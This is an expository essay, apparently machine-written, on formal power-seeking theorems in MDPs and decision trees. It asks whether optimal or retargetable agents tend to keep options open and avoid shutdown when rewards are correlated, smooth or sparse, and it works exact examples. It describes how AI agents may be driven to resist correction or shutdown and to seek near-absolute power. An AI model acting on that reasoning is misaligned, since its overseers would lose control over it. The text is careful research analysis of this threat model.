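# Power-seeking when rewards are smooth, correlated or sparse across states

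## Rewards, options and the assumption of independence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some actions serve a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals behave alike. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who must reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible, and who will probably start by driving to the nearest airport. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested that gaining power is one of these widely useful actions. If they are right, a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist being switched off or corrected, almost regardless of what the goal is.

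A claim about "most goals" needs a way of counting goals. Turner and colleagues represented a goal by assigning a number to each state of the world, drew the numbers at random, and asked how often the best course of action keeps options open. Their first theorems assumed that each number was drawn independently from the same distribution. Few real goals fit that assumption. A person who likes one arrangement of a room will usually like a nearly identical arrangement about as much, and most goals concern only a few aspects of the world. Such structure can strengthen the tendency to keep options open, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on which outcomes resemble each other.

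### States, policies and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every time step it spends there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A reward three steps ahead therefore counts for an eighth of its value when γ = 0.5 and 97% when γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues call agents with γ close to 1 farsighted.

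In a world without chance, a policy and a starting state together fix the whole future path. The visit distribution f summarises that path as a discounted count of visits to each state. If the path runs s₀, s₁, s₂ and then stays in s₂ for ever, the count is 1 for s₀, γ for s₁ and γ²/(1−γ) for s₂. The entries always add up to 1/(1−γ). The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of rewards, and the optimal value of a state is the largest such sum that any policy can reach from it:

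V*(s) = max over available f of Σ f(s′) R(s′).

The set of available visit distributions depends only on how the world works, while R depends only on the goal. "Having more options" roughly means having a larger set to maximise over, but some members of the set shouldn't be counted. For example, an agent that can stay forever in either of two states can also alternate between them. Alternating earns a weighted average of the two rewards, so it never strictly beats staying in the better state. Turner and colleagues call such possibilities dominated.

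### A fork with three outcomes

In the smallest environment where the question arises, an agent first chooses between left and right. Left leads to A, which can represent shutdown, and the agent stays there forever. Right leads to a junction where it chooses between B and C, which are also permanent. Suppose the three rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution and the agent is very patient, with γ approaching 1, so that the single step at the junction is negligible. Going right is then best whenever B or C has the highest reward of the three. Ties have probability zero, so by symmetry each outcome has the highest reward with probability 1/3, and going right is best with probability 2/3.

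That figure is an optimality probability, meaning the probability, over a distribution of reward functions, that some optimal policy takes a given action. By the same counting, if one action leads to a single permanent outcome and the other to a free choice among k outcomes, the second is optimal with probability k/(k+1). Turner and colleagues apply this to a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which the agent can settle in any of eleven states. If one of those states represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions.

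The 2/3 probability of going right in the fork depends partly on the agent's patience. As the discount factor γ falls towards 0, the agent compares only the next states, A and the junction, and the probability drops to 1/2.

The later versions of the paper, titled *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, which should seriously limit where the theory applies. Many training methods use rewards to adjust an agent's parameters step by step, and nothing guarantees that the finished agent maximises those rewards. An optimality probability of 2/3 therefore describes the world's layout and a distribution of goals, and using it to predict what a trained system will do takes further argument.

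### POWER

Turner and colleagues also wanted to measure how much control a state gives, whichever goal the agent turns out to have. Their measure, POWER, averages the optimal value over the distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over being where it already is. The discounted weight left for all later steps is γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by the inverse turns a long sum into an average reward per step.

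For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of n independent draws is n/(n+1). State A offers no choice, so its POWER is 1/2. The junction has POWER 2/3, and the starting point, for a patient agent, has POWER 3/4. The junction's POWER equals the probability that going right is best only by coincidence. If high rewards are more common than low ones, so that a reward falls below x with probability x², the POWER of A rises to 2/3 and that of the junction to 4/5. Going right is still best with probability 2/3, because optimality probability depends on which outcome ranks first, whereas POWER depends on how good the best outcome is.

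Delay in reaching outcomes lowers POWER. Turner and colleagues compare a state that can reach three permanent outcomes after a one-step wait with a state that can reach two immediately. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the first state has more POWER only if the discount factor γ exceeds 2/3.

Comparing POWER with empowerment, an older measure that ignores rewards, helps show the role of the reward distribution. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* describes empowerment in a deterministic environment as the logarithm of the number of sensor states an agent can reach in a set number of steps, and criticises it for needing an arbitrary horizon. The junction's empowerment is log 2 whether B and C are very different or almost identical. POWER can reflect how different they are if the distribution of reward functions tends to give similar outcomes similar rewards, but a distribution that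 draws each outcome's reward independently does not.

POWER also assumes an agent able to find the best policy for any goal it receives. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say an ordinary buyer has the power to win. The thesis describes a world with five permanent outcomes, two of which are each reached by a single action among an astronomical number. If rewards are uniformly distributed, an agent that acts blindly can expect the average reward, 1/2, while one that has found the three easy outcomes can expect 3/4, and one with full knowledge can expect 5/6. Turner's amended definition replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

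### When the more powerful state is a detour

In the plain fork, the action that leads to more POWER is also more likely to be optimal. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives a small environment where the opposite holds. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3.

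Adding a path from A to the junction turns the fork into a case with exactly these numbers. The agent can still stay in A for good, but it can now reach all three outcomes from there, so A has POWER 3/4, against 2/3 for the junction. An agent whose best outcome is B or C still does better by going straight to the junction, because passing through A would delay it by a step and give it a lesser reward during that step. Going to A is therefore optimal only when A is the best of the three outcomes, which happens one time in three.

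*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post written after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy objected to an earlier reading of the theorems, illustrates the same structure with a choice between college and trade school. College leads to two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its graduates can still go to college. Trade school therefore leaves more careers open, but going straight to college is best for most goals because most goals do not involve the trade. The post no longer aims to prove that agents always head for the most powerful states, because where an optimal agent goes depends on where it starts.

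The plain fork avoids the problem because its branches never rejoin. Choosing A permanently rules out B and C, and choosing the junction permanently rules out A. Many decisions of practical concern, including shutdown, plausibly have this structure. However, a result about POWER under a new distribution of rewards does not automatically apply to the probability that an action is optimal.

### Independent and exchangeable rewards

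Rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each state's reward is a separate draw from the same distribution. "Identically" means no state is favoured in advance, and "independent" means learning one state's reward gives no information about any other's. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists the scope of the early theorems as infinitely farsighted optimal policies in finite, deterministic MDPs with IID, continuous and bounded rewards.

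Turner and colleagues wrote that they assumed identical distributions because they could prove little of interest otherwise. A suitably tailored distribution can favour any part of an MDP. For example, if only A ever has a positive reward and every other state has zero reward, going left is always best. Some restriction on the distribution is therefore unavoidable, and IID is the simplest one that favours no state.

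It is stronger than the fork requires. The argument for 2/3 used only the fact that swapping the labels A, B and C changes nothing. Rewards with this property are called exchangeable, and IID rewards are a special case. Suppose someone hides a single prize behind A, B or C at random. The three rewards are now dependent, because finding the prize at B rules out the other two, but going right still wins two times in three. Equal positive correlation among all three outcomes leaves the 2/3 in place as well, although it narrows the gap between the best outcome and the average one and so lowers the junction's POWER. Dependence alone does not disturb the count, then. Uneven dependence can, when some pairs of outcomes are more alike than others. (Later theorems drop the IID assumption and count relabelled versions of a reward function instead.)

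Independence across states is an odd model of a goal because it makes the rewards of similar states unrelated. If a robot's environment has a separate state for each position of a chair, then under IID rewards, the values of having the chair ten and eleven centimetres from the wall are as unrelated as those of a tidy room and a burnt one. Turner and colleagues note that typical environments are regular. For example, a robot's position in a suite of three similar rooms can be split into a room number and a position within the room. They use this regularity to match one set of outcomes with another, but IID rewards don't reflect it.

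With IID rewards, the probability of going right depends on how finely the modeller describes each branch. Suppose the modeller splits B into B with the lights on and B with the lights off, and counts these as separate permanent outcomes. Nothing of substance has changed, but there are now four independent draws, three of them to the right, so the probability of going right rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Splitting shutdown in the same way instead lowers it from 2/3 to 1/2. If the two versions of B always earned the same reward, splitting B would not change the probability.

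### Correlation, kernels and Gaussian processes

Correlation measures this resemblance between two states' rewards on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when one reward is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 when a linear function of one doesn't help predict the other. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two rewards' standard deviations, which measure how widely each reward varies.

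Listing a covariance for every pair of states soon becomes unmanageable, so modellers use a kernel, a rule that computes the covariance from the states themselves. A common choice lets it fall with the distance d between two states:

k(s, s′) = σ² exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

Here σ² is the variance of each reward and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which rewards stay strongly correlated. The rewards of two states have correlation 0.61 when the states are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three.

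A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal, with covariances given by a kernel. Each draw is a reward function in which neighbouring states have similar rewards and distant states have nearly unrelated ones. As the kernel's length scale ℓ shrinks towards zero, the draws approach IID normal rewards. As ℓ grows without limit, every state has the same reward and no action is better than another. If all states share one mean and one variance, their rewards are still identically distributed but not independent. Normal rewards are unbounded, unlike those in the early theorems, but the expected maximum of finitely many of them is finite, so POWER is still well defined.

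### Smoothness and sparsity as stand-ins for simplicity

Structured rewards are of interest partly because real goals may be simple, in the sense of having a short description. The usual formal measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. Smoothness and dependence on few features are related to it and are much easier to work with.

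A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 squares. If each square's reward is drawn independently from 256 equally likely levels, recording all the rewards takes 80,000 bits, or 8 per square, and no encoding does better on average. If the rewards instead come from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of ten squares, a few hundred values and a rule for filling in the gaps reproduce them closely. If each reward is a weighted sum of five known features of the square, such as its column number or how many coins it contains, five weights are enough to specify all the rewards.

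How long a reward takes to describe is only loosely related to how smooth or sparse it is. A chessboard pattern, with reward 1 on squares whose row and column numbers add up to an even number and 0 elsewhere, takes one line to describe, though every square differs from the squares that share an edge with it. Winning at chess is also a simple goal, yet moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. A sparse reward can be long to write down if it depends on a single feature through a lookup table with thousands of arbitrary entries. A smooth reward can be too, if it passes through arbitrary values that must be specified to many decimal places.

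"Sparse" can mean that a reward is non-zero in few states or that it depends on few features, and the two are easy to confuse. On a grid of 10,000 squares, a reward for standing on one particular square is non-zero in only one state but depends on both coordinates. A reward equal to the column number depends on only one coordinate and is non-zero almost everywhere.

Smoothness requires a measure of distance between states, and sparsity in features requires a list of features. The MDP includes neither, so the modeller has to choose them. Two modellers who agree on every state and action can still disagree about whether B is closer to C or to A, and so about which of the fork's outcomes should have similar rewards.

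## What the general theorems prove about dependent rewards

Until 2021, Turner and colleagues had proved their theorems on option preservation only for IID rewards, so a modeller who thought B and C were alike could not use them. An early version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* concedes that power-seeking might rarely be optimal for goals drawn from more plausible distributions. Turner and colleagues suspected otherwise and gave the examples of rewards for cleaning rooms, making coffee and creating a vaccine for a deadly virus, none of which a deactivated agent can earn. These examples make the suspicion reasonable, but without a reward distribution they don't establish how likely power-seeking is to be optimal.

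### From independent rewards to orbits

In 2020 Turner tried to remove the assumption that rewards are IID. His post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* originally included proof sketches for rewards that are not IID, but he later deleted them, noting that the actual theorems probably looked different from what he had expected. The post does extend the early results to agents that discount the future, to environments with chance, and to environments where the next state depends on several earlier ones. It still assumes an optimal agent and a finite, fully observable environment.

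The 2021 version of the paper replaced those sketches with theorems that hold for any distribution of rewards. The rewards can be correlated in any pattern, and the distribution can even put all its weight on a single known reward function. But the conclusion is weaker, because it concerns the whole collection of distributions that result from relabelling the states, and the modeller's original distribution is only one of them.

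A relabelling φ moves rewards between states, so that state φ(s) receives the reward that s had before. Applying φ to every reward function in a distribution D gives a relabelled distribution, and the orbit of D is the set of all distributions obtainable in this way. Now let f₁(D) and f₂(D) be two quantities that depend on D, such as the optimality probabilities of going right and going left. By the paper's definition, f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions if every orbit satisfies

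(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

Ties count for neither side, so a few members of an orbit can decide the comparison when most are tied. But the inequality has to hold in every orbit, so no orbit can have a majority that favors the other side.

In the fork, for example, a sceptic might propose a reward function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to everything else. If rewards can be permuted only among the three outcomes, its orbit has three members, which assign the 1 to A, B and C respectively. Going right is optimal for two of the three.

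### Exchanging one branch for part of another

The theorems compare two branches by whether one contains a copy of the other. A set of visit distributions contains a copy of a second set if some exchange of states turns the second set into part of the first. In an exchange, each state either trades places with one other state or stays where it is.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state. If the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available after a′, then for most reward distributions, at every discount rate, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ and is at least as likely to be optimal. The POWER result requires that the agent cannot return to the starting state after a′, and the optimality result requires that no third action leads into the branch following a or the branch following a′.

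In the paper's running example, an agent that goes left can later stay in one state or alternate between it and a neighbour. An agent that goes right can do the same in a matching pair of states, and can also stay in the second state of the pair. The right branch therefore contains a copy of the left branch plus one extra option. For a patient agent with independent uniform rewards, that option raises POWER from 7/12 to 2/3.

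Theorem 6.13 applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the share of time they eventually spend in each state matters, not the route they take. The paper calls this long-run pattern a recurrent state distribution. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the remaining patterns, then for most reward distributions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. A corollary is that these agents tend not to settle in any given permanent state. They may still pass through a state they could have settled in, but they can't pass through shutdown, so they tend to avoid it completely.

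The proof of these results can be outlined briefly. Let V_right(R) and V_left(R) be the best values the agent can get in the right and left branches under reward function R, and suppose the exchange φ maps the left branch to a copy of it inside the right branch. Take any R for which going left is strictly better, and let R* be R after the exchange.

Every path on the left has a copy on the right, and the copy earns under R* exactly what the original earned under R. The best value on the right under R* is therefore at least V_left(R). In the other direction, each path on the left now earns what its copy on the right used to earn, so the best value on the left under R* is at most V_right(R). Together these give

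V_right(R*) ≥ V_left(R) > V_right(R) ≥ V_left(R*).

Going right is strictly better under R*. Since the exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, at least as many members of the orbit favour going right as favour going left. The argument for distributions has the same form, with probabilities in place of values.

This argument doesn't require rewards to be independent across states. It requires only that R* belong to the orbit, which is true by definition. But if R varies smoothly across states, R* may be jagged, and a modeller who expects smooth goals would give it little or no weight.

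### When the majority becomes a probability

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote that "most" gives each member of the orbit equal weight, though people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In the paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, they would expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever the theorems apply. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is prior information. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may still find it hard to specify the members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

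Smoothness is also prior information, but it concerns which states resemble each other, not whether a goal is good. A modeller can have this information without knowing anything about what the agent wants.

The question of weights doesn't arise for distributions whose orbit has only one member, which Lemma B.3 of the paper covers. At least half of every orbit must agree with the theorem's inequality or be tied. If there is only one member, it must meet this condition, so the inequality holds outright. The paper mentions IID rewards as an example, but any exchangeable distribution qualifies.

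The lemma also gives a quick way to refute a claim about most distributions, since any such claim must hold for IID rewards. The detour environment described earlier is a counterexample with IID rewards, so Turner and colleagues conclude that an action leading to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal for most distributions.

The lemma therefore allows dependent rewards, but only if the dependence is the same for every pair of states. With a kernel that decreases with distance, the dependence varies between pairs, so the lemma does not apply.

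### Five outcomes in two rooms

A small example shows how much a majority of the orbit can differ from a probability. A patient agent chooses between a small room with permanent outcomes A1 and A2 and a large room with permanent outcomes B1, B2 and B3. Exchanging A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 puts a copy of the small room inside the large one, so the orbit theorems apply. With IID rewards, the large room contains the best outcome with probability 3/5.

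Now suppose that three of the five outcomes always share one reward, while the other two have separate rewards. The three values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so each is the highest with probability 1/3. Each of the ten ways to choose the three matching outcomes gives a distribution, and these ten distributions make up the orbit. The table gives the optimality probability of each room and, for rewards uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER.

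| Where the three matching outcomes are | Relabellings | Small room optimal | Large room optimal | POWER of small room | POWER of large room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in the small room, one in the large | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| One in the small room, two in the large | 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All three in the large room | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the first two rows, the probabilities add up to more than 1 because both rooms contain the shared reward and can be optimal together. Three relabellings favour the large room, six are tied and one favours the small room. This three-to-one ratio satisfies the definition of "most".

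The one exception is the relabelling that makes the three matching outcomes neighbours in the large room, which a modeller who believes in smooth rewards might well choose. The large room then offers only one distinct reward while the small room offers two, so choosing the small room is optimal with probability 2/3. Exchanging A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 turns the exception into a case that favours the large room, as the proof requires, but the matching outcomes are then A1, A2 and B3, which are split between the two rooms.

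If someone chose the three matching outcomes at random, the resulting distribution would be exchangeable and Lemma B.3 would apply. On average over the ten relabellings, the large room is optimal with probability 73% and the small room with probability 57%. So the reversal depends on knowing that the matching outcomes are all in the large room, and matching alone doesn't cause it.

The reversal doesn't require perfect correlation either. If the rewards are normally distributed, and the correlation among B1, B2 and B3 rises from 0 to 1 while everything else stays independent, the probability that the large room is better falls continuously from 3/5 to 1/3, dropping below 1/2 before the correlation reaches 1.

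The example treats the two rooms unequally because A1 and A2 remain independent. If they are also neighbours, smoothness should make them alike. In the extreme case where each room has a single reward, each room is optimal with probability 1/2. The small room gains an advantage only when the outcomes in the large room are more alike than those in the small room.

The exchange argument applies when swapping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 leaves the joint distribution of those four rewards unchanged. The small room is then as likely to beat its copy inside the large room (B1 and B2) as to lose to it. The small room can beat the large room only if it also beats this copy, and B3 can only help the large room. The small room is therefore no more likely than the large room to be strictly better, however B3 is correlated with the other rewards.

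This condition is much weaker than exchangeability of all five rewards. With a Gaussian process that has a constant mean and a kernel depending only on distance, it holds whenever B1 and B2 are as far apart as A1 and A2, and A1 is as far from B2 as A2 is from B1. A large room that contains a mirror image of the small one meets both requirements. The inequality can therefore hold outright for smooth rewards if the large branch repeats the spacing of the small one, but it is no longer guaranteed if the outcomes in the large branch are closer together.

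If the exchange changes the distribution, a weaker guarantee may still hold. Suppose that whenever a reward function favours the small room, its exchanged version is at least δ times as probable. Then the probability that the large room is strictly better is at least δ times the probability that the small room is strictly better. For exchangeable rewards, δ is 1. If a distribution halves a reward function's probability for each extra bit in its description, and describing the exchange takes ten bits, δ is about 1/1,000. The true probability may be much higher than this lower bound. In the exceptional case of the five-outcome example, δ is 0 because the exchanged reward functions break the rule that B1, B2 and B3 match.

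### Retargetable decision-makers

The 2021 theorems guarantee their result for only half of each orbit and apply only to optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) improves on both points. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing from a set of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if relabelling the parameter can turn every choice of A into a choice of B.

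The stronger version of this property requires n relabellings for each orbit. Each one must turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. The relabelled parameters must all be different and belong to the set of parameters under consideration. Every parameter that favours A then has n partners of its own that favour B, so at least n times as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A. B therefore does at least as well as A in at least n/(n+1) of the orbit.

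The introductory example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three final outcomes: death by a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, which make up the orbit. Death is the best outcome in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so a maximising agent survives in two-thirds of the orbit. Here n, the number of fruits, is 2. A third fruit would raise n to 3 and the guaranteed share to three-quarters.

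The same bound holds for many other ways of deciding:

- An agent that minimises utility also survives in four of the six orders, since death has the lowest utility in only two.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility. It picks death with probability above 99% when death is worth 10, but that happens in only two orders.
- A satisficing agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It is certain to survive in two orders and has an even chance in the other four, so it never favours death.

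Turner and Tadepalli also prove the bound for agents that choose the best of several random draws and for agents that pick at random from a top fraction of the options. Utility minimisers behave like maximisers here, which suggests that the result depends little on good decision-making. It comes from the number of outcomes on each side, and therefore from how the modeller divides the world into outcomes.

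The theorem applies to learned behaviour only if the training procedure is capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave, and the theorem doesn't apply. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, to be much more retargetable.

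The same game shows that "most" depends on what the modeller relabels. A player has five possible first moves. Suppose that all of them lead to death except climbing down a ladder. If the agent takes the move with the highest immediate reward and the modeller relabels the moves, the agent picks a fatal move in four-fifths of the orbit. If the modeller instead relabels the states that the agent can reach later, climbing down is optimal for most reward functions.

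A larger n does not solve the problem of correlation. Suppose going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to 500, so n is 500 and the bound is 500/501. Suppose also that the 500 outcomes on the right always share one reward, which is independent of the reward on the left. The orbit has 501 members, one for each outcome that could have the independent reward. In 500 of them that outcome is on the right, and going right is always optimal, while going left is also optimal half the time, so the bound holds exactly. But the remaining member is the distribution the modeller started with, and under it each direction is optimal with probability 1/2.

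Some of the large numbers in the treatment of Montezuma's Revenge have this character. For an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees after 1,000 steps, n is the number of screens that require leaving the first room divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Leaving makes many more screens possible, partly because more combinations of points and carried items can appear on them. A player whose goal had nothing to do with the displayed score would regard many of those screens as equivalent. (Turner and Tadepalli treat rewards that depend only on the items carried as a separate case.)

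Their definition can be restricted to structured rewards, because the set of parameters need not contain every relabelling. A modeller could admit only smooth reward functions and count how many each orbit contains. However, the theorem then requires the relabelled reward functions to be smooth too. In the five-outcome example, if the modeller admits only reward functions that give B1, B2 and B3 the same reward, the permitted relabellings swap A1 with A2 or reorder the outcomes in the large room. None of them turns a preference for the small room into a preference for the large one, so the theorem gives no bound.

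### Larger sets of lotteries

All the results so far rest on relabelling. Some choices can be compared more directly, because one option includes everything the other offers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) analyses both kinds of choice in one framework, so readers can check exactly where symmetry enters.

The framework replaces MDPs with finite decision trees. An agent moves through choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and a utility function assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Each strategy determines a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, and its power depends on the size of the set of lotteries it can choose from.

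Tarsney draws the utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions, which are meant to express ignorance of the agent's goals. The distribution must be symmetric (that is, exchangeable). It must be regular, meaning that every region of possible utility functions with non-zero volume has non-zero probability. It must also be almost surely non-uniform, meaning that an agent indifferent between all outcomes has probability zero. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

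A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, for every distribution that meets the conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

Under the simplest ranking, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries contains all of the other's and some extra ones. By Proposition 1, this ranking is weakly and strictly convergent, but not absolutely convergent. Weak convergence is immediate because extra lotteries can't lower the best expected utility. For strict convergence, Tarsney shows that each extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set under some utility function. The same is true under all sufficiently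 close utility functions, and by regularity this neighbourhood has positive probability.

That proof doesn't use symmetry, so the result holds for correlated utilities, including smooth ones, as long as the distribution is regular. Perfect correlation violates regularity and can make the strict part fail, though the weak part still holds. For example, if B1 and B2 always have the same utility, an agent that can already bring about B1 gains nothing from access to B2.

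Proposition 2 concerns a more demanding ranking, in which the set of lotteries available in the weaker position lies entirely in the interior of the set available in the stronger one. The agent in the stronger position can take any lottery available in the weaker one and shift a little probability between any two outcomes. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can therefore move some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it strictly prefers the stronger position. This makes the ranking absolutely convergent. The proof doesn't assume symmetry or regularity and works for each non-uniform utility function separately, so no pattern of correlation can affect the result.

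These results cover some of the goals usually thought to be instrumentally convergent. A dead agent cannot affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival is at least as good under every utility function. Free information also never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it.

The argument about survival depends on how the modeller defines outcomes. In the fork, A is a separate state that the agent can't reach by going right and then sitting idle. A goal might assign a high reward to being switched off, and neither B nor C would satisfy it. Tarsney's argument assumes that idleness and shutdown lead to the same lottery over final outcomes, which is plausible for goals about the outside world but false for goals about the agent's own condition.

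A more serious limitation is that inclusion is rare. Tarsney accepts that most if not all real choices involve trade-offs, where each action rules out something the other leaves open. He compares such options using permuted inclusion, which ranks one position above another if the first position's lotteries include a relabelled copy of the second's. The fork and the two rooms are both cases of this kind.

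Proposition 3 shows that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent, and here the proof does need symmetry. It relies on a set of lotteries and its relabelled copy being equally likely to contain the better option. This fails for the small room and its copy when B1, B2 and B3 share a utility and A1 and A2 don't, and the agent then prefers the small room with probability 2/3. That distribution also fails to be regular, but losing symmetry is enough to make the conclusion fail, since a regular distribution with correlations close to 1 would give almost the same probability.

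Even with symmetry, a position that ranks strictly higher may not be a more likely choice. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, where going up leads to a single lottery and going down leads to a choice between two:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

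Going down offers a copy of the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, plus a second lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down and takes the second lottery. Each preference has probability 1/2. The copy is never the unique best option because it lies halfway between the other two lotteries. The lotteries here have correlated values even if the outcomes' utilities are fully independent, because they contain the same outcomes in different proportions.

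Proposition 4 restores the strict result by requiring the relabelled copy to lie in the interior of the larger set. Its proof uses the equal chances from Proposition 3, so it also depends on symmetry.

### Limits on prediction and the case of near-absolute power

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can be weakly convergent while its strict part is strictly convergent. The proof uses two positions in a world with n outcomes. In one, the agent can eliminate any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/(n+2), leaving each of the others at 1/(n+2).

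An agent that is easy to please assigns utility 0 to one of n outcomes and 1 to the rest. It prefers the power to eliminate, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with (n+1)/(n+2) from the power to promote. An agent that is hard to please assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. With five outcomes, its expected utility is 3/7 from the power to promote and 1/4 from the power to eliminate. Either agent has symmetric utilities if the special outcome is equally likely to be any of the n. These utility distributions aren't regular, but regular distributions can approximate them arbitrarily closely.

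The hard-to-please agent has a sparse utility, meaning it is non-zero for only one outcome. If nobody knows which outcome that is, sparseness preserves symmetry, so the earlier propositions still hold. But sparseness does affect which kind of power the agent wants. A modeller who knows only that utilities are symmetric can't predict which of the two positions the agent will choose.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, its options would include every possible lottery over outcomes, so no other position would be better for it under any utility function. Because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. This argument does not depend on symmetry either. Tarsney expects it to be informative about agents with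 a good chance of gaining such power. He expects it to be much less informative about agents in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable outcomes, such as a quiet private life.

Correlation still affects how much risk an agent would accept for near-absolute power. If its best outcome has utility 1, a failed attempt has utility 0, and the position it already has is worth u in expectation, then an attempt that fails with probability p is worth making only if p is less than 1 − u. If the agent can already secure an outcome that closely resembles the best one, u might be 0.98, and it would accept a risk of failure of up to 2%. If everything within its reach is very different from the best outcome, u might be 0.5, and it would accept up to 50%.

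## Exact calculations with three correlated outcomes

The fork, with one outcome, A, on the left and a free choice between B and C on the right, is small enough to solve exactly when rewards are correlated. Suppose the three rewards are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent is patient enough to ignore the step at the junction. The results below follow from standard formulas for normal variables, not from the power-seeking papers.

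### When B and C are alike

Let B and C have correlation ρ, and let A be independent of both. Going left is best when A − B and A − C are both positive. Each difference has mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is the variance of A plus the covariance of B and C, which is 1 + ρ. The differences therefore have correlation r = (1+ρ)/2.

Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation r are both positive with probability

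1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) lists this formula with its extensions to three and four variables. Statisticians usually call it Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes proposed it earlier. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) explains it geometrically. If we rescale the two variables to make them independent, the quadrant where both are positive becomes a wedge with angle π/2 + arcsin(r). Independent normal variables with equal variances are spread evenly in all directions, so the probability of landing in the wedge is its angle divided by 2π, which gives the formula.

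Substituting r = (1+ρ)/2 gives the probability that A is best, and subtracting that from 1 gives

P(right is best) = 3/4 − arcsin((1+ρ)/2)/(2π).

| Correlation of B and C | Right is best | Expected better of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.750 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.551 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.516 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

The tendency to go right fades slowly as the correlation ρ between B and C rises. The probability of going right also equals 1/2 + arcsin(√(1−ρ)/2)/π, so its excess over one half shrinks roughly with the square root of 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.9 still leaves about 30% of the excess found with independent rewards, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves about 10%. Even when B and C are very similar, the strength of the tendency therefore depends on how similar they are.

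### What the choice is worth

The last column of the table comes from a simple identity:

max(B, C) = (B + C)/2 + |B − C|/2.

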